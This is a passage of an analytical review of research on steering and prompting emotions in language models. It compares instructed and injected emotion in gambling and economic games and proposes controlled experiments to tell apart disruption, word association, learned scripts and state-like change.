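Tak and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, across all their tasks, instructed emotion agreed more strongly with the human predictions than injected emotion did, but they judge the injected effects to be more human-like. Both can be true because their effect size, Hedges' g, grows with the size of the shift. A fall in gambling from 50% to zero gives a g of about 1.41, more than three times the value for a fall to 30%, even though frightened people don't refuse every gamble.

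### An imagined scene before a card game

A prompt can also suggest an emotion without naming it or asking the model to act it out. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models write about 100 words on an imagined event that would make them happy, sad, angry or anxious. They then presented the passage as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling, and the model went on to play a game.

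The game was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player starts with a $2,000 loan and draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money overall because of large penalties. The other two pay only $50 per draw but make money overall. The player has to learn which decks are good by playing, and gains a point for each draw from a good deck and loses one for each draw from a bad deck. In a 2008 study of people, those in a happy mood improved faster early in the game, while those in a sad mood improved more gradually.

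Ho and colleagues tested GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B in three set-ups. The "Query" set-up gave the model a list of past results. "ReAct" had it write brief reasoning before each choice, and "Reflexion" had it maintain a short note on strategy. Each combination ran with 18 random seeds.

Three human readers identified the intended emotion in about 95% of a sample of the passages. This shows that the passages conveyed the emotions, but not that writing them changed the models. The models' own ratings aren't evidence of such a change either, because their instructions were to rate the emotion in the text and not to report their own.

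Anger had no reliable average effect. In each of the 12 combinations, Ho and colleagues compared angry and neutral play on profit and on the scores for the first 20 rounds, the next 20 and all 40. Only 2 of the 48 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 2.4. Both came from Qwen3-4B with ReAct, where anger lowered profit by 18 percentage points.

A small effect is still possible. Anger lowered the 40-round score in nine combinations, raised it in two and left it unchanged in one. The average change was −2.1 points, equivalent to one choice in 40 moving from a good deck to a bad one. The experiment was too small to detect a change of that size in any single combination. With Reflexion, the set-up that came closest to human learning, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about three or four choices in 20. Qwen2.5-7B with ReAct scored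 zero in every neutral run, so it apparently learned nothing that anger could disrupt.

After finding no general pattern, the researchers looked for narrower effects of anger. In the Query set-up, anger reduced the number of different decks that the two Qwen models tried in their first ten rounds by about 0.85 standard deviations. It increased that number by 0.33 standard deviations in GPT-oss-20b and 0.56 in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B also chose the same deck three times in a row about 11 rounds sooner under anger (p = 0.0003), while GPT-oss-20b did so later.

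With Reflexion, an angry GPT-oss-20b that began with bad decks recovered less in the next 20 rounds than a neutral one. To examine why, Ho and colleagues fitted the model's choices with

P(deck d) ∝ exp(βμ_d + γσ_d)

Here μ_d is the average result from deck d so far, and σ_d is an uncertainty term that is larger for decks the model has tried less often. A high β means the model relies on what it has learned, and a high γ means it tends to choose less familiar decks. In the third block of ten rounds, β was lower under anger.

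The paper concludes that anger made the model less sensitive to penalties. But μ_d combines penalties with rewards, so a lower β means the model responded less to results of either kind. Between rounds 20 and 40, γ was higher under anger, which complicates any claim that anger simply reduces exploration. These findings need to be tested in a new experiment, with the predictions stated in advance.

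Tak and colleagues point out that, in people, a mood tends to influence judgement more when its cause isn't obvious. The models showed the opposite pattern, since an explicit instruction had extreme effects and an unlabelled scene had almost none. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if emotional prompts work mainly by indicating what behaviour the user wants.

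### What the models write before choosing

The reasoning texts that Tak and colleagues publish support this interpretation. When told to be afraid and given a choice between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, Qwen3-8B first writes that "the user wants me to pretend to be a human experiencing fear". It then infers that fear might make waiting seem dangerous, so a frightened person would take the $100.

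With a fear direction added at strength 100, the model writes "I'm shaking" and doesn't mention pretending. It sometimes adds that it isn't shaking. It also blames the user's writing for making it panic, although the question contains nothing frightening. People can similarly mistake a leftover mood for a reaction to what is in front of them. But the model may just be producing a plausible explanation for the fearful words it has already written.

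In this run, the model loops and misreads the question, so its final choice of $100 could mean that it prefers the $100 or that it considers the $100 worse. The unsteered model also goes back and forth about interest rates, though without confusing the two options, so long hesitation alone isn't a sign of fear.

With anger, the failure is reversed, and the instructed model gives the poor answer. Told to be angry and offered a choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B considers how to express frustration and answers "Indifferent", reasoning that an angry person wouldn't care. When an anger direction is injected at strength 80 instead, the model's reasoning shows suspicion that the question is a trap and complains that the answer is obvious, but the model still picks the $30.

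The clearest example of reasoning about emotion comes from a moral question in which one option saves one life for certain and the other has a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. Qwen3-4B, instructed to be afraid, correctly calculates that the second option saves 3.5 lives on average. It still chooses the first, because fear is supposed to make people prefer certainty.

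No amount of risk aversion can justify this choice, because even the worst result of the second option saves two more lives than the first. A frightened person who understood the question should have no reason to choose the option that saves only one. The model appears to have applied the rule "frightened people choose the certain option" to a case where it makes no sense.

These few selected examples don't show how often each kind of reasoning occurs. Written reasoning also doesn't fully show what determines an answer, as in the unsteered run where Qwen3-8B's reasoning supported "Indifferent" but its final answer was the 30 dollars.

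### Theory or simulation

Tak and colleagues compare instructed and injected emotion to two accounts of how people understand each other's minds. According to "theory-theory", people predict what someone will do from general beliefs about psychology, such as the belief that fear makes people cautious. According to simulation theory, people imagine themselves in the other person's position and use their own decision-making to predict what that person will do. Tak and colleagues suggest that instructed emotion resembles using a theory, while injected emotion is closer to simulation.

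The first half of the analogy fits well. The instructed models state their beliefs about emotion and draw conclusions from them, and in the moral example a general belief overrides the details of the question. This half of the analogy also explains the all-or-nothing results, because "frightened people avoid gambles" doesn't specify how good a gamble has to be before a frightened person accepts it.

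The comparison between steering and simulation is weaker. In simulation theory, a person deliberately imagines someone else's situation, keeps that imagined state separate from their own, and attributes the resulting decision to the other person. A steered model does none of this, and steering changes the process that makes the decision, which is closer to altering someone's mood than to asking them to imagine another person's. The analogy holds only in that the emotion affects the decision without a stated belief about emotion as an intermediate step.

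Injecting an emotion direction can make a model write fearful words, which then become part of its context. They serve as a premise much as an instruction would, and the model can reason from them that someone who is shaking should avoid risks. So even if the model never writes something like "the user wants me to pretend", it may still be following a learned script.

Researchers could test the distinction by giving the model a false theory. They could tell it that frightened people in a certain town always gamble, then ask it to act like a frightened resident. If the model uses the theory, it should gamble more. If researchers instead inject fear and ask the model for its own choice, with the same statement included as background, the statement should affect its choice much less, unless the model notices its fearful words and applies the theory to itself.

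### Whether written reasoning increases the effect

Lin and colleagues found that emotion steering moved the answers of 18 of their 23 models more when the models reasoned in writing first, although reasoning might be expected to protect a model by giving it time to check the payoffs. The average of their published drift magnitudes over all 23 models is 0.225 without written reasoning and 0.256 with it.

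Very little of the additional movement was in the direction that human studies predict. Average aligned drift rose only from 0.028 to 0.030, falling in 13 models and rising in 9. Some individual changes were much larger. Phi-4-mini's aligned drift as ultimatum responder fell from 0.343 without reasoning to 0.038 with it, while InternVL3-1B's rose from 0.052 to 0.381. A model's apparent agreement with people can therefore depend on whether it reasons before answering.

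In Qwen3's thinking mode, Lin and colleagues found that answers changed more as the reasoning grew longer, and that longer reasoning contained more emotional words. They suggest that an early emotional bias accumulates because each biased step influences the next. The word count is weak support for this, since longer texts contain more words of every kind, and the rate of emotional words per hundred words would be more informative. Difficult scenarios might also produce both longer reasoning and less stable answers, although a separate analysis across models found that a scenario's difficulty was little related to how much reasoning changed the effect.

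The accumulation may be unrelated to emotion. When Lin and colleagues added a random direction instead, reasoning increased drift magnitude in 19 of the 23 models, and the average rose from 0.228 to 0.263. Any disturbance has more chances to change the reasoning in a longer text. If each token had a 0.1% chance of making the reasoning diverge, about 10% of texts would diverge within 100 tokens and 63% within 1,000. Steering also acts on every token of the reasoning, so longer reasoning receives more steering.

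Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by auditing the reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on individual words written by steered models and used it to flag suspect answers. Given one answer it should flag and one it shouldn't, the classifier ranked the first as more suspect 81% of the time. The model then got a second turn to reflect on each flagged answer. The table shows the drift magnitude for the five models they audited.

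| Model | No written reasoning | Written reasoning | Reasoning with audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.283 | 0.264 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.179 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.203 | 0.297 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.221 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.228 | 0.246 | 0.237 |

The audit reduced movement by 4% to 9%, and aligned drift barely changed. In all five models, turning off written reasoning would have reduced movement more. The table includes no control in which the model reconsiders randomly chosen answers, so the reduction might come from a second attempt rather than from detecting emotional reasoning.

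### Why more rational models can move more

These results are compatible with the finding by Tak and colleagues that reasoning makes choices more rational. Their tests treat choices as rational when they are consistent with one another, and a model's choices can meet that standard yet still change a great deal when researchers add an emotion, which is what drift magnitude measures.

A player who maximizes expected value accepts half of the 320 gambles, while one with a utility exponent of 0.7 refuses them all. If fear turned the first player into the second, half of the answers would change, but the choices within each condition would still be perfectly consistent. By contrast, a model that always picks the first option would show no drift, because it ignores both the payoffs and the emotion.

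Reasoning can also make a small change in preferences more visible. Suppose steering lowers the value of a gamble by 5 dollars for two models that previously valued it the same as the sure amount. A model that responds weakly to value (τ = 0.1) now gambles 38% of the time instead of 50%, while a more sensitive model (τ = 0.5) gambles only 8% of the time. The more sensitive model's choices change more than three times as much, even though the gamble lost the same value for both.

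This probably explains part of what Tak and colleagues found, since reasoning sharply increased their models' sensitivity to expected value. It fits the results of Lin and colleagues less well. If reasoning had mainly turned human-like changes in preference into clearer choices, aligned drift should have grown along with drift magnitude, and reasoning should have amplified the effects of random directions less than those of emotion directions. Instability over a long text is the more likely explanation in Lin and colleagues' models.

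Written reasoning may also mask, in models, some of the effects emotions have on people. Anger makes people rely more on stereotypes, apparently because they think less carefully, while sadness makes them examine evidence more closely. Tak and colleagues tested this with cases such as a professor accusing a student of cheating. Each case had two facts on either side and one prejudicial detail, such as the student being on academic probation. Neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much weight Qwen3-4B gave that detail, whether the emotion was instructed or injected.

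Tak and colleagues suggest that the model could not think carelessly because they made it reason in every condition. Safety training that discourages stereotyping could also explain the result. For future work, they propose limiting the reasoning to different lengths, which would show whether anger has more effect when a model can do just enough reasoning to compare the options.

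## Testing other explanations of the shift

A fear-steered model that refuses a good gamble matches what most human studies predict, but a change resembling a state of fear is only one possible reason. The steering may also disrupt the model's computation, act directly on its attitude to risk or fairness, make certain words more likely, or trigger a learned script about how frightened people behave. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the added direction, the wording of the options or the task.

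### General disruption

Lin and colleagues also steered all 23 of their models with random directions. The table shows results with written reasoning, averaged over all the games.

| Model | Drift magnitude, emotion | Drift magnitude, random | Aligned drift, emotion | Aligned drift, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.393 | 0.401 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
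| InternVL3-1B | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.071 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.297 | 0.305 | 0.021 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Average of all 23 | 0.256 | 0.263 | 0.030 | 0.003 |

Random steering moved answers slightly more than emotion steering did, so a large drift magnitude is not evidence of an emotional effect. But aligned drift was on average about ten times as large under emotion steering. In Gemma-3-4B, emotion directions did no better than random ones on either measure.

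Most of the changes in answers under emotion steering could therefore come from disruption, with a small added emotional effect in some models. Equal numbers of changed answers don't prove this, because the two kinds of steering might change different answers. If each changed 40 out of 100 answers independently, about 16 would change under both. An overlap close to 40 would suggest that the options are nearly tied on certain questions, so any disturbance can change the answer.

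The two drift magnitudes are also closer than expected. With written reasoning, drift under emotion steering ranges from 0.126 to 0.393 across the 23 models, and drift under random steering is higher in every model by only 0.005 to 0.008. The gap between two unrelated kinds of disturbance would normally vary more from model to model. Such a uniform gap suggests that much of the drift has a cause common to both conditions, such as near-tied answers or some other difference between the steered and unsteered runs. Running the steering code at zero strength would check for the second cause, because any answers that changed could not be due to the added vector.

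The low aligned drift under random steering depends on how the answers were scored. A random direction carries no emotion, so it has no predicted effect to score against, and Lin and colleagues don't explain what they used instead. If they assigned predictions at random, the average would automatically be near zero. If they scored the same random run against the predictions for all six emotions, the predictions would cancel out in the stag hunt and the escalation game, where one emotion should increase the behaviour and another should reduce it. They would not cancel out for the ultimatum responder, where most emotions are predicted to increase rejection.

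Under that second method, we can infer something about the responder from the average. With written reasoning, emotion steering gave Llama-3.2-1B an aligned drift of 0.329 in this role. The same drift under random steering would have added 0.329/9 ≈ 0.037 to the average over nine roles. The actual average under random steering was 0.006, so the other eight roles would have had to lower it by about 0.03, which is possible but unlikely.

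Results from random steering in each game would answer the question directly, but Lin and colleagues publish only the averages across games. The responder's results matter most because this role accounts for more than half of the aligned drift. The model normally accepts almost every offer, so random steering could produce much of that drift.

Lin and colleagues do not report the number or length of the random directions, which also affect the comparison. Principal components normally have length one, but a vector of 2,048 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution has a length of about 45, so without rescaling it would be a much stronger intervention than the emotion direction. The comparison also needs at least 19 random directions to reach the usual 5% significance level.

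Random directions are also a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to anything the model represents, and that alone may keep it from moving choices in an orderly way. A stricter control would randomly reassign the same 241 event descriptions to the six emotions and rebuild the directions, which would then reflect ordinary differences between descriptions but not emotion.

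Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, used a control of this kind. They studied four open models in 144 simple two-player games and computed a direction for how strongly the payoffs favour one action. In two Qwen2.5 models, this direction had a larger effect than each of three directions built after shuffling the games. In Llama 3.1, even a random direction changed the model's preferences, so finding that a control has no effect in one model doesn't show that it would have none in another.

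Reversing the steering provides another check. If f(α) is the rate of gambling at strength α, researchers can divide the change into two parts:

directional part = [f(α) − f(−α)] / 2

common part = [f(α) + f(−α)] / 2 − f(0)

Suppose a model gambles 50% of the time without steering, 20% with fear added and 60% with fear subtracted. The directional part is −20 percentage points and the common part is −10. Disruption should mostly affect the common part, because disruption doesn't depend on which way the vector points.

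Adding and subtracting a direction can have a large effect in common, even when the direction works. *Persona Vectors in Games* steered Qwen 2.5-7B with an altruism direction, computed from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish instructions. Adding the direction raised the average dictator gift from 15 dollars to 55. Weak subtraction made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger subtraction raised its offers again in the dictator and ultimatum games. A researcher who tested only strong subtraction would have concluded that the direction worked backwards.

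### A direct push on the choice

A direction can also change choices systematically without representing an emotion. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* describes a direction in Llama-3.1-8B derived from two versions of a dictator-game prompt that differ only in calling the player "generous" or "selfish". The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many simpler features, and kept the features that consistently distinguished the two prompts across several wordings.

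They then added the direction to prompts that contained neither word. It had a large effect on trust-game investment and public-goods contributions, and it also raised ultimatum offers and the lowest offer the model would accept. Answers to three short reasoning puzzles barely changed, so the direction doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

The ultimatum result is the most relevant to emotion. The altruism direction made the model give more money away and also demand more from others, which suggests that the direction represents fairness as much as kindness. Tak and colleagues found the same combination under sadness, with larger dictator gifts and more rejections of unfair offers. If their sadness direction overlaps with a fairness direction, the overlap could produce both results without any contribution from sadness.

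Emotion and altruism probably overlap somewhat. Some of the features that distinguished the "generous" prompt from the "selfish" one promoted sentiment words, and about 90% of these promoted negative words, such as "sad" and "hate", although neither prompt described an emotion. However, swapping the sentiment features between the two prompts hardly changed how much the model gave, while swapping features linked to words such as "split", "equal" and "zero" changed it substantially. The sentiment features therefore accompanied this model's choice but did little to cause it. An emotion direction could likewise contain a few features about fairness that cause most of the shift.

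The same kind of intervention can change risk preference. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles. After each choice they kept the gamble it had picked and replaced the other, which gradually showed what kinds of gamble it preferred. They then looked for the direction in the model's activity that best predicted these preferences.

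Adding this direction made the model choose the risky option more often in four gambles, including one between a 5% chance of $100 and a certain $5. Subtracting it made the model more cautious. The direction also changed the model's estimates of how risky 150 real activities are, such as bungee jumping. The appraisal-tendency account predicts that fear will reduce gambling and raise estimates of danger, so a fear direction that did both might be little more than a reversed risk direction.

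Researchers can measure the overlap between two directions by the angle between them. Ma (2025), in *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, does this for the dictator game, comparing directions for features of the prompt, such as the player's age, with the direction along which the model's decision varies. For an emotion direction v and an altruism direction a, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle:

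cos(v, a) = v·a / (‖v‖ ‖a‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Subtracting the part of v that lies along a removes the overlap:

v⊥ = v − [(v·a) / (a·a)] a

An emotion vector's small overlap with another direction can still matter if that direction has a large effect. The altruism direction raised trust-game investment by about 27 percentage points. If effects add up, an emotion vector of the same length and a cosine of 0.2 with the altruism direction would raise investment by about 5 points through the overlap alone. Investors' aligned drift in the study by Lin and colleagues averaged less than 2 points, though in smaller models.

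To remove both altruism and risk from an emotion direction, researchers need to subtract the part that lies in the plane containing the altruism and risk directions. Subtracting one after the other doesn't work if those two directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose altruism is (1, 0, 0), risk is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the emotion direction is (0, 1, 1), which has no altruism component. Subtracting the risk component leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 1), which points partly away from altruism. Subtracting the part in the plane leaves (0, 0, 1).

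Removing the overlap is useful but can mislead in two ways. First, later layers can recompute altruism from what remains, so a direction that is perpendicular to altruism at the steered layer may still act through it. Researchers can check for this by measuring how far the activity at later layers points along the altruism direction. Second, the overlap may be part of how the emotion works. If fear makes people gamble less by changing their attitude to risk, a good fear direction should overlap with risk preference, and removing that overlap should shrink its effect on gambling. A better test is then to compare the fear direction with a reversed risk direction on tasks that involve no risk. An unpleasant emotion should change which unfair offers a model rejects, but a reversed risk direction shouldn't.

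Steering can also change a choice through a signal that the model normally makes little use of. In the untuned version of Qwen2.5, Ferraz and colleagues could read the payoff signal from the model's activity, but its strength had no detectable link with the model's choices beyond what the payoffs explained. Strengthening the signal still shifted the model towards the favoured action in all nine games where that action was better whatever the opponent did. Similarly, if fear steering changed how a model gambles, that wouldn't show that a frightening story in the prompt affects gambling by the same mechanism.

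### Word association

A fear direction could raise the score of the verdict "unsafe" in Zhou's building inspections, as well as lower the score of "gamble". Steering could also directly raise the score of the answer "REJECT" in the ultimatum game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* sorts features by meaning using a list of negative sentiment words that includes "reject", "refuse" and "decline" alongside "hate" and "afraid". If a model groups these words in the same way, a direction for any unpleasant emotion could increase rejection without changing the model's evaluation of the offer.

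Using letters as answers helps, but a steering direction can still favour one letter over the other. Ferraz and colleagues therefore removed the part of their payoff direction that did this. Almost the whole effect then disappeared when they steered at layer 79, close to the model's output, but most of it survived at layer 65. So steering at layer 79 had mainly made the model favour one letter, while steering at layer 65 had influenced something that came before the choice of letter.

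The same check would be useful for the risk direction, which worked best in one of the last layers of Gemma-2-9B. In Zhu and colleagues' published sample prompt, the gamble is option A. If the gamble was always option A in their steering test, a direction that made the model more likely to answer "A" would have looked like one that made it prefer risk.

Zhu and colleagues also provide some evidence against word association. They built a second direction from single words by taking the model's activity for words such as "danger", "threat" and "peril" and subtracting its activity for words such as "safety", "certainty" and "protection". This direction had little effect on the model's gambles, while the directions derived from the model's own behaviour clearly changed them. An association with danger was therefore not enough to change these choices much. But isolated words may produce a poor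 direction, and the model answered with letters, so its answers contained no danger-related words for the association to make more likely.

Swapping the labels would test the explanation more directly. Researchers could call the sure 5 dollars "Shelter" and the gamble "Danger" in half of the prompts, and swap the names in the other half. Suppose the unsteered model gambles 50% of the time under either labelling, while the fear-steered model gambles 20% of the time when the gamble is called "Danger" and 40% when it is called "Shelter". The average fall of 20 points can't come from the names, since each option has each name equally often. The names explain why the fall is 10 points larger than average under one labelling and 10 points smaller under the other. If word association were the whole explanation, the fear-steered model would gamble more than 50% of the time when the gamble was called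 "Shelter".

If word associations explained steered behaviour in general, we would also expect a model's choices to follow its language. They often don't, which weakens the case for that explanation. *Persona Vectors in Games* describes a trust game in which the other player has already betrayed the model. Adding a forgiveness direction makes the model write about rebuilding confidence but send less money, often around 30 dollars. In a game where the model decides how much to pay someone it has harmed, strong altruism steering tripled the ratings of how altruistic its answers sounded but raised the payment by only half.

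Researchers could also compare the fear direction with a direction for fear as a topic. They could compute the topic direction by contrasting calm texts about fear, such as encyclopaedia entries on phobias, with equally calm entries on digestion or the weather. The texts about fear would use similar words to those used to compute the fear direction, but nobody in them would be afraid. If adding the topic direction reduced gambling as much as adding the fear direction did, the subject matter would be enough to explain the result.

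### A learned script

A coherent pattern of choices across several games would rule out many simple associations as the explanation. But the model could still be following a script for how emotional people behave, learned from stories and psychology textbooks. That script would also produce choices that match predictions from published research.

One view is that the steered model is playing a role rather than undergoing a state-like change. An actor playing a nervous gambler turns down bets because the role requires it, without thinking the bets are bad. A steered model might likewise continue the text as a frightened character would, while the part of its computation that compares payoffs stays the same. Instructing a model to be afraid often seems to have this effect, since the model may then refuse a bet at any price.

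On the other view, it doesn't matter where the pattern came from. Language models learn everything from training, including arithmetic, and few people would deny that a model which reliably adds large numbers is adding. If fear steering changes choices in unrelated tasks without any instruction, and those choices still respond to the payoffs, then something in the model functions as a fearful state. People also learn part of their emotional behaviour from others, and we don't call their fear a script because they learned some of it.

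The second view fits the meaning of "state-like change" used here, which refers to the pattern of choices, not how it arose. But the first view suggests a difference that experiments can test. A narrow script applies only in situations the model recognises, while a broad change alters how it weighs outcomes even in situations that no story or textbook describes.

Unfamiliar tasks can help distinguish a narrow script from a change in how the model weighs risk. If researchers hide a gamble in an invented setting with unusual payoffs, a script should lose its effect, while a change in how the model weighs risk should carry over. Findings that most people wouldn't guess, such as the effect of sadness on bets with unknown odds, also help. However, that finding was published well before Qwen3-4B was trained, so the model could have learned it.

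Researchers could also ask the steered model to advise a calm stranger. If the model is only imitating how frightened people behave, its advice should stay the same, because the stranger isn't frightened. If the steering has changed how the model evaluates gambles, its advice should become more cautious too. *Persona Vectors in Games* similarly rewrote its games to have the model predict another player's decision instead of making its own. One limitation is that adding a fear direction at every token may make the stranger seem frightened as well.

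Choices alone may never show whether a fear-steered model is acting afraid or valuing gambles differently. The untuned and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases, yet Ferraz and colleagues found that the payoff signal influenced the answer much more strongly in the tuned version. Their method could also be useful for studying emotion. If fear steering leaves the internal signal for a gamble's value unchanged but weakens its link to the answer, the model is probably overriding its own comparison, as an actor would. If the signal itself falls, the fear has affected how the model values the gamble. A sufficiently detailed script might also change the signal, but the two explanations would then differ mainly in terminology.

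### Whether a steering direction has a unique meaning

Even a direction that passed all of these tests would not be the only one to do so. Let s be the score that determines whether the model gambles. For a small addition, the score changes roughly in proportion to the steering strength:

s(h + αv) ≈ s(h) + α(g·v)

Here g lists how sensitive the score is to each number in the activity. If g is (1, 1, 0), the directions (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 5) both raise the score by 2α, even though they change different numbers. Adding any vector perpendicular to g to a direction doesn't change its effect on this choice.

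Testing more choices narrows the possibilities only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. To this approximation, an experiment that measures 100 choices leaves at least 3,996 independent directions that could be added to v without changing any of those choices. A match with human behaviour therefore can't show that v is the model's fear direction, or that the model has a single direction for fear.

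The risk experiments provide a real example. Zhu and colleagues computed one direction from the model's choices and another from the prices it said it would pay for the same gambles. In the first layer, the entries of the two directions had a correlation of −0.63, so the directions were largely opposite. The correlation rose to 0.04 in layer 10, 0.48 in layer 25 and 0.64 in layer 41. Adding either direction at layer 39 changed the model's gambling, though the two were far from identical even in the late layers. Ferraz and colleagues similarly concede that their controls don't prove that what remains of their payoff direction after removing the answer letters is uniquely about strategy.

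This argument shows that we can't conclude a vector is fear just because it makes the model cautious. It doesn't affect the claim that adding a particular vector, built from fearful texts in a stated way, changes choices in a particular pattern. That claim becomes more general if several fear directions, built from different texts and by different methods, all produce the same pattern. What they have in common is then more likely to be the cause than the peculiarities of any one of them.

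Independent evidence about the vector also helps, because the argument applies only to inferences from the measured choices. Two vectors with the same effect on gambling may activate very differently when the model reads about a break-in or an overdose. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion vectors on such situations before steering with them, which excludes many vectors that would have passed a behavioural test by chance.

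### A design that would separate the explanations

One experiment could test most of these explanations by steering a single model with six kinds of direction. A model like Qwen3-4B would suit this test because, without steering, it accepts about half of Tak and colleagues' gambles when it reasons before choosing.

| Direction | How to build it |
|---|---|
| Fear, anger and sadness | Stories with each emotion, compared with neutral stories on the same topics |
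| Random | 99 random vectors, and 99 built from the same stories with shuffled labels |
| General unpleasantness | The average direction for unpleasant emotions other than the one under test |
| Emotion as a topic | Calm texts about the emotion, compared with calm texts about other subjects |
| Altruism | The same dictator-game prompt with "generous" and with "selfish" |
| Risk preference | The model's own earlier choices between gambles |

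Researchers would scale every vector to the same fraction of the typical activation length, for example 10%, 20% and 40%, and test both adding and subtracting it at the same layers. Vectors of equal length may still disrupt the model by different amounts, so they would also give the steered model arithmetic problems and questions about the stated payoffs. If one vector lowers accuracy more than another, they could compare the two at strengths that lower it equally.

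Four tasks would be enough for a first test: choosing between a gamble and a sure amount, advising a calm stranger on the same gamble, stating the lowest acceptable ultimatum offer, and dividing money in the dictator game. The gambles should be worth between half and three times the sure amount. The first two tasks should swap the option labels between prompts, and the last two should require numerical answers. Each task should also have a version that disguises the familiar game in an invented setting.

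The predicted signs must be fixed before anyone sees the results. Fear should reduce gambling and anger should increase it, following the appraisal-tendency account, while anger and sadness should both raise the lowest acceptable offer. Sadness should also increase dictator gifts. The list should include predictions of no change, with a limit such as 5 percentage points, so that a direction that moves everything counts as a failure. The explanations then predict these results:

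| Explanation | Gambles under fear and anger | Offers and gifts | Comparison that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Less response to payoffs under both | No consistent direction | Random directions do the same, and reversing the sign doesn't reverse the shift |
| Unpleasantness | Same direction under both | Lowest acceptable offer rises under every unpleasant emotion | The general unpleasantness direction does the same |
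| Push on risk preference | Opposite directions | Little change | The shift disappears without the overlap with the risk direction |
| Push on altruism | Little change | Gifts and lowest acceptable offers rise together | The shift disappears without the overlap with the altruism direction |
| Word association | The shift follows the labels | Little change, because the answers are numbers | The topic direction does the same |
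| Narrow script | Opposite directions in the familiar version | The textbook pattern | The shift fades in the disguised version and in advice to a stranger |
| State-like change | Opposite directions, with better gambles still more attractive | The pattern predicted for each emotion | The shift survives disguise and new labels, and no single control reproduces it |

Several explanations could be partly right, so the sizes of the effects matter as well as their signs. Suppose the unsteered model gambles 50% of the time, and steering with the 99 random directions produces rates between 43% and 56%. Fear lowers the rate to 30%, general unpleasantness lowers it to 44%, the topic direction lowers it to 47%, and anger raises it to 62%. Disruption can't easily explain the fear or anger results, since both rates lie outside the random range. Unpleasantness might account for 6 points of the 20-point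 drop under fear, but it would predict that anger also lowers the rate.

Suppose also that fear steering without the risk overlap leaves the rate at 46%. Most of the effect on gambling would then come from a change in risk preference. The ultimatum game would show whether the fear direction does anything else. If fear steering raised the lowest acceptable offer from $2 out of $10 to $3.50, while the reversed risk direction left it at $2, risk preference could not explain that increase. The fear direction would be changing two unrelated choices. Unpleasantness could still explain the higher minimum offer, so the researchers would need to check whether the general unpleasantness direction raised it by the same amount.
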